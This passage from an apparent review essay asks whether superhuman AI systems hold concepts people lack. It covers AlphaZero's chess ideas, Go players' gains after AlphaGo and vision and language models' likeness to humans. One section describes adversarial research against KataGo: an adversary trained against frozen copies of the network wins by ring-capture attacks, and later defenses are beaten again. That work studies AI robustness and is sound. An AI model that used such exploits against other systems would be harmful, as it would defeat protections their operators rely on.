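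Other researchers could use the published puzzles to run a better version of the test with more players, but they cannot reanalyze the original answers because Schut and colleagues withheld the players' solutions to protect their privacy.

### What kind of gap the examples show

The examples mostly suggest that people lack these concepts only in the mildest sense, because the concepts combine or weight familiar ones in new ways. Once the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's moves, they could usually explain them in existing terms. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players develop expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero learned its own.

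In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop for an attack, but the attack leads only to a draw. AlphaZero instead protected its position with a small pawn move to f3, which kept its advantage. The grandmaster admitted being too attracted to forcing lines and called AlphaZero's choice "technically strong" but still within the human perspective.

Some examples may not involve a missing concept. In one, AlphaZero moved its queen to a1, keeping the queens on the board despite a dangerous pawn advance. It could do this because it had found a defense that used a knight sacrifice. The grandmaster said they would have worried about the advance. Schut and colleagues attribute the difference to computing capacity, which people cannot gain by studying a puzzle. Another example, the forced draw, reflects a difference in aims, since AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent were equally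 strong, while people hope for mistakes.

The queen retreat to c1 remains the best candidate for a concept without a word. The grandmaster who faced this puzzle captured on h5 instead, thinking this was White's only way to equalize, and so missed the whole plan of moving the queen on to c4 and bringing the rook and bishop over to attack on the queenside. But Schut and colleagues suggest an ordinary reason for the mistake, that White's pieces already stand ready to attack the king, so players are likely to keep attacking there.

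A sentence such as "move your attack to the other side if you can't break through" might have been enough to help this player find the queen move. We can't tell, because nobody in the experiment received a verbal description. A follow-up could give some players a description in ordinary chess terms and others only the examples, then compare the two groups on new puzzles.

The study gives no evidence that there are concepts people can't learn. The players called some ideas "something new" or "not natural". These comments support Schut and colleagues' claim that the applications were surprising, but a surprising application can still use familiar concepts.

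### Learning, memorizing and copying a style

Unlike a memorized move, a learned concept can be used in new positions. The grandmasters' phase 3 puzzles were new to them, so memorizing AlphaZero's solutions to individual puzzles cannot explain their gain.

A player can also pick up a general habit, such as being slower to win back a lost pawn, without understanding when it works. This falls between memorizing and learning a concept, and it would help in some new positions and hurt in others. A good test therefore has to include similar-looking positions where the usual human move is right. The puzzles did not test this, because Schut and colleagues selected all of them as examples of AlphaZero's concepts.

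Records of tournament play cover real competition and many more players than a controlled experiment, but nobody controls what the players study. The records can show whether human play changed after people gained access to strong programs, but not which concepts, if any, were involved.

### AlphaZero's ideas in human chess

People began studying AlphaZero's chess long before researchers mined its activations. In *Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analyzed its games and described recurring patterns. Schut and colleagues mention one of these, its tendency to play on the flanks by advancing the pawns at the edges of the board with moves such as a4 and h4.

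Flank-pawn attacks are easy to name and describe, so they don't need a new concept. People could learn from AlphaZero how often such an advance works and what is worth giving up for it. Schut and colleagues make a related criticism that people who look through a program's games tend to notice patterns that fit ideas they already have.

The concept that the grandmaster reportedly failed to learn involves the same kind of pawn advance. In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to push the h-pawn, and in the other it advanced the a-pawn to a6. *Game Changer* had described such moves four years before the preprint appeared, so at least part of the idea was already available to strong players. The grandmaster even considered advancing the a-pawn but decided against it. Recognizing the positions in which such a move works is therefore much harder than knowing that AlphaZero tends to play it.

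Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta asked in *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) whether human players had been adopting the program's ideas. Schut and colleagues describe this work as raising preliminary questions, which is weaker than showing that players had learned new concepts. An increase in flank-pawn advances would also be hard to interpret, because players prepare with several engines, copy one another's successful openings and read the same books. A move can therefore spread widely even if few people understand it.

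### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides better evidence because the programs available to players changed clearly. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any human, to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game.

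The quality score of a move is

100 − (KataGo's chance of winning after its own best move − its chance after the player's move),

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. A player can therefore score well without choosing the same move as the program, which avoids the main problem with the grandmasters' scores.

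The quality of professional Go play had changed little for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. After 2016, this move tended to come earlier in the game, even though the growing archive of past games should have made it come later.

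Before superhuman programs, these new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves were still worse, but by only 0.09 points. Professionals could now leave known sequences with almost no loss in score.

Shin and colleagues then looked for signs that players had only memorized the programs' moves:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
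- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. These replies improved as well.
- They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. New moves still came earlier in the game than before.
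- They added 600,000 moves from simulated games between programs to the archive, dated just before the change. A move that a player had copied from such a game would then no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together, these tests make it very unlikely that the improvement came only from memorizing whole sequences. They do less to rule out other kinds of memorization. A new Go position can still contain a familiar pattern in one corner, so a player may use a memorized local sequence after move 21. Players also study how to punish mistakes, so a reply to an opponent's unusual move may come from memory too. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorization cannot be the whole explanation, and their results support that.

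Other work suggests that copying did play a part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison between human moves in games from the past 300 years and the moves a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose in the same positions. They agreed more often over time, with a steep rise from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The paper offers the hypothesis that people copied the program's solutions and kept using them. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, since players could copy some moves and still understand enough to improve on others.

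The players may have improved because of the programs or for some other reason. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on how AI has changed elite play, describes two studies that bear on this. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go moves stayed relatively stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. The timing suggests that players needed a program they could use to analyze their own positions, and that seeing AlphaGo's games in 2016 was not enough. Schut and colleagues likewise suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

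The other study compared players who had access to such a program with Go players in the Korean army who did not. Unlike their peers, the soldiers did not improve significantly. This is evidence that the programs caused the gain, although military service may also affect how much and how seriously people practice.

The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. He interprets this as convergence between people and programs. If he is right, people had already discovered, over centuries of play, much of what the programs recommend for the opening. But the first few moves are weak evidence of how players handle the fights that follow,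 so this result does not contradict the improvement in quality of play.

Beheim also gives an example of how moves can spread or disappear without anyone learning a concept. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, one eighth move in a particular opening became popular and had a respectable record. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, said that it was poor, and it soon vanished from professional games. Some players may have worked out why he disliked it, but others could have just trusted him. Professionals may trust a program's evaluation in the same way, so a change in which moves people play is weak evidence of what they understand.

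Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style that does not depend on particular moves. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when the fates of many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. To calculate it, they used KataGo to predict who would control each part of the board, added a stone at a random point, and recorded which predictions changed together. They used these changes to build a matrix of the links between groups and areas, and took its largest eigenvalue as the position's tension.

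Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, toward the level in games played by Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play. Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the rise, because stronger players today have lower tension than weaker ones. Simple habits about where to place stones don't explain it either. Modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move and touch an opponent's stone more often than earlier ones did. These habits would be easy to copy, but Leela Zero doesn't show them more strongly than people do.

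Memorizing moves alone would be unlikely to produce such a general change. But it is harder to credit superhuman programs with all of it, because tension started to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. It peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, which used Monte Carlo tree search but played well below professional level. Professionals could have picked up ideas from a weaker program, but the early rise might also have other causes, such as the spread of online play. The exact starting date is also uncertain, because there were only about 150 games in each four-year period.

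Modern professionals also find these positions difficult. When the outcome is still open, their error rate rises steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs in the comparison seem to keep theirs low throughout. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle weak groups early because their working memory is limited, while a program can leave several fights open at once. Players may have learned from programs to accept more complicated positions without learning everything the programs use to handle them.

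## Where a superhuman Go program's concepts differ from the human ones

KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues used to judge professional moves, treats certain large groups of stones as safe when the opponent can capture them, a mistake that a beginner can avoid. Every Go player has a concept of a safe group, so this mistake lets us compare the human concept with the program's in the rare positions where they differ.

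### When a group of stones is alive

Stones of one color that connect along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with the best play, and dead if its owner can't save it.

A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can fill an eye only if this takes the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes always has another liberty left, so the opponent can never fill either one. If a group lacks two eyes, players check whether it can connect to a living group or capture some of the stones around it. When two players are each trying to capture such a group from the other, the player whose group has more liberties usually wins, so they count liberties.

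Sometimes a group forms a closed ring around enemy stones. People need no special rule for this. They count each liberty once, wherever on the ring they start, and can often save the ring by capturing the stones inside it.

### How a novice-level program beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo rather than moves that are good in general.

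The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. They blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of rollouts), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. The last two figures are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, but even this much search clearly did not remove the weakness.

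The adversary plays Go at a novice's level. It ranked around 17 kyu on a public server, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by building a small group that looks dead, which KataGo surrounds with a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In a typical game this took more than a hundred moves, and for most of that time KataGo had simple ways to save its stones. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

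Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more of the top Go programs. The weakness is therefore general rather than tied to one exact sequence of moves, and a person can understand it.

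### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that a ring of stones is complete in one and has a gap in the other. They chose pairs where this change hardly affected the score and left the best moves and the status of every group the same. To a human player the two positions are practically identical, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

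Wang and colleagues then looked at KataGo's activations. Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel has one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the complete ring and the broken one. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a version trained to handle rings. These channels did not stand out when the ring was already broken and they moved an irrelevant stone.

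These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may not cause the mistake. The trained version began to differ from the original in earlier layers, especially around layer 21, so layer 26 may only pass on an error from those layers. Wang and colleagues also only compared the activations, and did not test whether changing them would change KataGo's evaluation.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the liberties of a ring more than once. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a group is a chain of four segments with one liberty each. In each layer, every segment takes the count from its left-hand neighbor and adds its own liberties:

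cᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ + cᵢ₋₁(t),

where ℓᵢ is the number of liberties next to segment i, and cᵢ(t) is the segment's count after t layers, starting from zero. In an open chain, the first segment has no left-hand neighbor, so the counts settle at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the last is the correct total. In a ring, every segment has a left-hand neighbor, so every count goes up by one in every layer. After 12 layers, the network would have a count of 12 for a group with four liberties.

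Double counting would explain why closing a ring matters so much, but nobody has traced such a count through KataGo. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine. If double counting is the cause, the network must give these counts too little weight, or they must not help much with large groups.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, many of which he had selected by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after more training against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

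Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defenses. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program by self-play with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points. They attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries:

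| Defense | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring and gift positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Long ring among many capturable stones | 512 | 81% |
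| Transformer | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did help. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games once the defended program had 4,096 visits. Programs also learned to beat any fixed adversary with fairly little computing power. After KataGo trained on positions from the first two attacks in the table, those attacks' win rates fell to 3% and 0%. But Tseng and colleagues could always train another adversary, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions of KataGo are safer.

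The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks are the cause. A transformer can move information between distant points in one step, so it doesn't have to pass a count from neighbor to neighbor. The transformer program was somewhat weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. If a program plays only copies of itself, rings in danger may rarely come up in its games, and training would then do little to teach it how to judge them.

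### A different concept, a faulty calculation or a patchwork

KataGo and human players differ in which ring-shaped groups they evaluate as alive, and there are at least three possible explanations. KataGo may have a different concept of a living group that gives the same answers as the human one in ordinary games. It may have the human concept but calculate it imperfectly. Or it may have no single concept, only many local rules that each cover some kinds of group.

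The pairs of positions suggest that a single concept or calculation fails in the original network. The same channels reacted to a complete ring in three quite different positions, including one that the researchers built by hand. A rule that counts liberties as in the example above would match human judgement on every group except those with a ring.

It is harder to say whether such a rule is a different concept or a bad calculation of a human one. We could describe the network as counting liberties wrongly, or as correctly calculating some other quantity that usually equals the number of liberties. The choice is only partly a matter of words. If the network also had the correct count somewhere in its activations and a faulty count overrode it, we would have good reason to say that it has the human concept but calculates it badly.

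Search results provide limited evidence about a program's concept of a living group. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. But any program that follows the rules will recognize a capture once it looks far enough ahead, whatever its concept of a living group. The search also relies on the network to decide which moves to examine, so it isn't an independent check on the network's judgement.

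The failed repairs are the best evidence for a patchwork. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the ring attack, distinguishes between a program that almost has the human concept, except for one or two bugs that training could remove, and one with so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. Tseng and colleagues' results fit the second case much better. Their successful ring attacks differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the attacks about equally easily, but a network that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed on the next.

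Wu gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defenses. He argues that the number of possible fights around rings is enormous and that too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to them. Each adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws and has no training incentive to find the others.

However, a patchwork in the repaired networks does not prove that the original had one. Training rewarded KataGo for handling the rings it encountered, and the easiest way to do so may have been to add exceptions to a single faulty rule. Evidence about the original network is more mixed. Partway through its training, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search, mostly by capturing large groups that were not rings. This suggests that KataGo's network was unreliable on large groups in general, although a moderate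 amount of search stopped these attacks.

The "gift" attack is a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a shape where it could normally capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The rule almost never affects the right move, so he suspects the network has overgeneralized from ordinary cases.

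The most likely account is that the original network had a fairly general way of judging groups that broke down on rings, and that the repairs added a patchwork of exceptions. Three experiments could test this:

- Researchers could build many rings and vary one feature at a time. KataGo already predicts who will own each point on the board, which would show how it judges each ring. If its errors follow a particular miscount, a single rule is probably responsible. If they depend on irrelevant details of the stones inside, a patchwork is more likely.
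- They could copy the activations of the suspicious channels from a position with a broken ring into one with a complete ring. A single faulty step should be correctable in this way for every kind of ring, while a patchwork would need a different change for each.
- They could train a probe to read the true status of groups in ordinary positions, then test it on rings. If it still gave the right answer when KataGo's own judgement was wrong, the network would have the human concept but fail to use it.

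Probes like Tomlin and colleagues', which were tested only on ordinary games, could not distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict nearly the same judgements in those games.

### Different without being better

A program's concept can differ from the human one because it is worse. KataGo's way of judging groups contributes to superhuman play in ordinary games, but the ring attacks suggest that it lacks a useful distinction people make, between having many liberties and counting the same few again. The attacks don't reveal any insight that people lack.

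In games, researchers can test whose concept is better by playing out the positions where the program and people disagree. When AlphaZero withdrew its queen to c1, the grandmaster's alternative gave up White's advantage, so AlphaZero's judgement was better. When KataGo leaves a ring of stones undefended, it loses the ring and usually the game. A program's overall strength doesn't show whose judgement is better in such cases, because it averages over thousands of positions where the disagreement never comes up.

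Schut and colleagues filtered AlphaZero's concepts by whether a student network could learn them. That filter would not reliably separate sound concepts from mistaken ones, because a student could learn its teacher's mistake just as well.

The ring attacks also bear on the theories of convergence, because they show that separately trained programs can match one another where they all differ from people. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer program all misjudge rings, and the adversary trained only against KataGo won a few percent of its games against each of the others. The programs may share a faulty concept, or they may only lack the same correct one.

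*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts the ring attack against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The objection has some force, because all these programs trained on the same game people play and still missed a distinction novices can learn. But threatened rings are so rare in ordinary play that a program loses almost nothing by ignoring them, so a defender of the hypothesis could reply that the programs learned a good summary of the positions they trained on. Human players rarely see such rings either, but they can apply the definition of a liberty to a shape they have never seen.

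## Whether vision and language models grow more or less human-like with scale

There are too few superhuman game programs to show whether machine-only concepts become more common as systems become more capable. There are many more vision and language models to compare with people, and they range from weak to better than human at the same task.

The results depend on what researchers measure. The most accurate image classifiers base their answers less on the parts of an image that people find important than less accurate classifiers do. A classifier's size and accuracy are almost unrelated to whether it groups objects as people do. Larger language models are worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read a word, but language models can sort objects much as people do.

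### Image features that people cannot see

Image classifiers use some features that are invisible to people. The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and Buckner's argument about inscrutable features draws on it. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

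average of y · f(x) > 0,

which means that its value tends to point to the right class. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even when someone makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They gave each class a wrong label by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog, then changed each dog's pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. People still see ordinary dogs in these pictures, so the labels look wrong to them.

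A new network trained on these pictures classified 43.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, even though its training should have taught it to call dogs cats. Guessing would give 10%. When the researchers assigned the new labels at random, so that visible features hardly predicted them, accuracy rose to 63.3%. Training on the original pictures gave 95.3%.

The new network must have learned something about real cats from pictures that show no cats. This resembles the teachability test for AlphaZero's concepts, because information from one network helped another with new cases. But the experiment transferred everything in the altered pixels at once, so it doesn't show whether the network has a few concise concepts that people lack or thousands of weak cues.

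Later work limits what follows from the experiment:

- Some altered images fool a network without containing any useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular network.
- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem.
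- People can partly predict the networks' mistakes. Buckner describes a study in which people guessed the label a computer would give an altered image, and for most of the images they did much better than chance.

Buckner suggests that people may miss these features because our vision is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. The gap may therefore be more in eyesight than in understanding, and an instrument that made the patterns visible might let people learn them. The experiment doesn't compare weaker and stronger networks, so it can't show whether such features become more important as networks become more capable.

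### Where the important parts of an image are

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks of different strength on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The main human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture that they thought identified the object. The game covered 196,499 images.

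For each network, the researchers calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. They compared the resulting map of the pixels that matter to the network with the map of the players' clicks. They then divided the correlation between the two maps by 0.66, which is the correlation between click maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

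The best network, DenseNet121, scored only 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Agreement fell among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network that was 63% accurate. Only 42 networks did better than one average map used for every picture, which mostly reflects people's tendency to click near the center.

Two observers can also agree on which part of an image matters and still use it differently. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people images with only some of the important pixels visible. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each image contained an animal. The researchers measured how quickly accuracy rose for both people and networks as more pixels became visible. The more accurate networks again tended to match people less well.

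Networks can become more accurate without becoming less human-like in these tests. Fel and colleagues trained several networks to minimize

loss = classification error + λ · (difference between the network's map and the human map),

where λ sets how much the human map counts. They call this method the neural harmonizer. It raised the score of one vision transformer from 28.7% to 72.6% and also improved its accuracy by about 4%. A higher score on the maps is unsurprising, since the network trained on such maps. But the network also became more human-like in the animal test, which was not part of its training.

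Whether networks become less human-like therefore depends on what training rewards. Fel and colleagues add that ImageNet has faulty labels, and that recent gains in accuracy may come partly from shortcuts that work only in this dataset. If so, some of the most accurate networks differ from people because they have learned to score higher on ImageNet without getting better at seeing in general.

### Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys

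Other researchers compare networks with the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a part of the primate brain that helps recognize objects. They fit a linear formula that predicts the activity of a monkey's neurons from a network's activations, then test it on new images. In the early years of modern image classifiers, the activations of more accurate networks predicted this activity better.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed. In tests of 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys, more accurate networks tended to be worse at predicting the neurons' responses. The same was true of 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons. The pattern also held for networks trained without labels or trained to resist altered images. Networks trained with the neural harmonizer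 predicted the responses significantly better than the best of the others.

The new recordings are a narrow sample because they came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 images. However, the researchers measured responses to many parts of each image, which helped explain the mismatch. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, while the best-fitting parts of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

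Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, followed the trend through newer networks. On Brain-Score, the fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At that peak, the best explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The researchers also tested several hundred networks from one software library, of which 111 were within the range of human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

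This rise and fall resembles Olah's conjecture that models' concepts become more human-like up to about human level and then more alien. But the fall begins at 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where networks are still clearly worse than people, so it can't be due only to networks discovering what people can't see. Linsley and colleagues also found that beyond this point, a network's size, depth, design and training data no longer explained how well it matched the neurons, which makes the trend hard to extend to future systems.

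### Judgments of similarity

Maps and neurons test how a network processes an image, while similarity judgments test how it organizes objects. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used answers from people who saw three images and picked the odd one out. The data contain 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people about 1,854 kinds of objects. To get a network's answer, they calculated the similarity of every two images,

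similarity = (x₁ · x₂) / (‖x₁‖ ‖x₂‖),

where x₁ and x₂ are the activations for the two images and ‖x‖ is the length of a list x. The two most similar images form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. Guessing agrees with people a third of the time. No model can exceed about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

Across roughly 80 networks, agreement with people had a correlation of only 0.099 with ImageNet accuracy and no relationship with the number of parameters. The training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, mattered much more. Two versions of the same network trained with different objectives agreed with people 45.8% and 52.8% of the time, though both were about 78% accurate.

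Networks can also contain the features people use but weight them differently. Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, one for whether the scene is indoors and one for whether it shows an animal. A dog on a lawn is (−2, 1), a cat on a sofa is (2, 1) and a lamp on a table is (2, −1). The cosine similarity of cat and lamp is 0.6, while that of cat and dog is −0.6, so the dog is the odd one out. Most people would pick the lamp. If we divide the first number by four, the two similarities swap and the lamp becomes the odd one out, although the network has gained no information.

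Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly fitted a linear transformation to the human answers and tested it on new images. It raised agreement from 50.5% to 53.8% for AlexNet, an early network with 57% accuracy on ImageNet. A version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, has 84% accuracy, and its agreement rose from 46.7% to 60.6%. The stronger network contained more of the information that people use, even though its untransformed activations agreed less with the human answers.

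After the transformation, networks trained on captions or on very large and varied sets of images all agreed with people about 60% to 61.5% of the time. Their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind made little difference. The networks represented animals and food well but were worse at grouping sports equipment or objects associated with royalty.

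In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler and others then used human judgments to change the networks, with a dataset that had grown to 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. The method fits people's broad grouping of objects while preserving which images are already close neighbors in the network. According to the review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the method raised agreement with people and improved performance on several vision tasks. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) extends the work to categories at different levels of detail.

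Recent results suggest that the gap between models and people remains but that training can reduce it. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared human judgments with those of embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers. The models' judgments matched people's only moderately, and the mismatch depended more on the task than on the choice of model within a given type. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used explanations of why people picked the odd one out to train models that handle both text and images. The training brought the models closer to human judgments and to brain scans from a separate dataset, and they remained competitive on standard tests.

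### Human-like concepts from language

Language models can answer the odd-one-out question directly. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million answers from language models and multimodal models, which also process images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

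Du and colleagues explained the models' judgments with 66 dimensions, which people could interpret. Some concerned meaning, such as whether an object is related to animals, and others concerned appearance, such as a fine-grained pattern. The dimensions resembled those derived from human judgments and also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are similar to people's but not identical. They did not test a series of models of increasing size, so their study does not show whether the similarity changes with scale.

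Other work also finds that language models' concepts resemble people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations learned only by predicting text could predict human judgments and resembled brain activity. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models organize concepts in much the same way as Wikidata, a public database of facts. People wrote both the text and the database, so we should expect some agreement.

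The match is weaker for concepts that depend on the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features unrelated to sensation or movement, but poorly on features that involve physical action. Training on images as well as text helped. Here the models lack something people have, so the gap belongs to H−M and is not evidence of machine-only concepts.

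### Reading times

People read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict. Researchers measure this with surprisal,

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it),

and test how well a language model's surprisal predicts people's reading times. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of human reading times. Without exception, the better a model predicted the next word, the worse its surprisal fitted the reading times. The larger models' predicted reading times were too short for names and too long for function words, such as conjunctions.

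Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models have memorized more of their training text. Suppose an article gives an obscure politician's first name and then the surname. A model that has memorized similar articles may give the surname a probability of one half, while most readers would find the surname very surprising. The model's surprisal is then 1 bit, which predicts far too short a reading time. This mismatch doesn't require a concept that people lack, because the model only has to have memorized more names than the reader.

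*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) traced the decline mainly to the amount of training text. Most models of modern size fitted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), then fitted them worse as training continued. This may explain why earlier researchers, who often used weaker models, found that better models fitted reading times better.

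*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests another reason for the decline. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the few words before it, and the paper found that the language models whose predictions were most like an n-gram model's fitted reading times best. Earlier studies had also found that word frequency helps to predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal. Reading speed may therefore depend heavily on simple word statistics. A person can read a rare word slowly and still understand it, so a model can predict reading times badly without having concepts that differ from people's.

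### Why the measures disagree

Errors in classification add another result that seems to point the other way. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on more data made somewhat more human-like errors, and Linsley and colleagues also report growing similarity in errors. Yet their own tests show accurate networks moving away from human attention and primate neurons. All of these results can be true, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Each measure can also change for reasons that involve no new concept:

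| What researchers compare with models | Trend | A possible cause other than a new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of an image that people find important | Match falls in the most accurate networks | Networks use backgrounds or other shortcuts |
| Monkey neurons | Match rises, then falls | Networks respond to backgrounds that the neurons mostly ignore |
| Human choice of the odd one out | Almost unrelated to accuracy or size, better with varied data | Networks weight shared features differently |
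| Human errors in classification | Somewhat closer match with more data | Training covers more of the situations people know |
| Human reading times | Match rises, then falls with more training text | Models memorize names and phrases |

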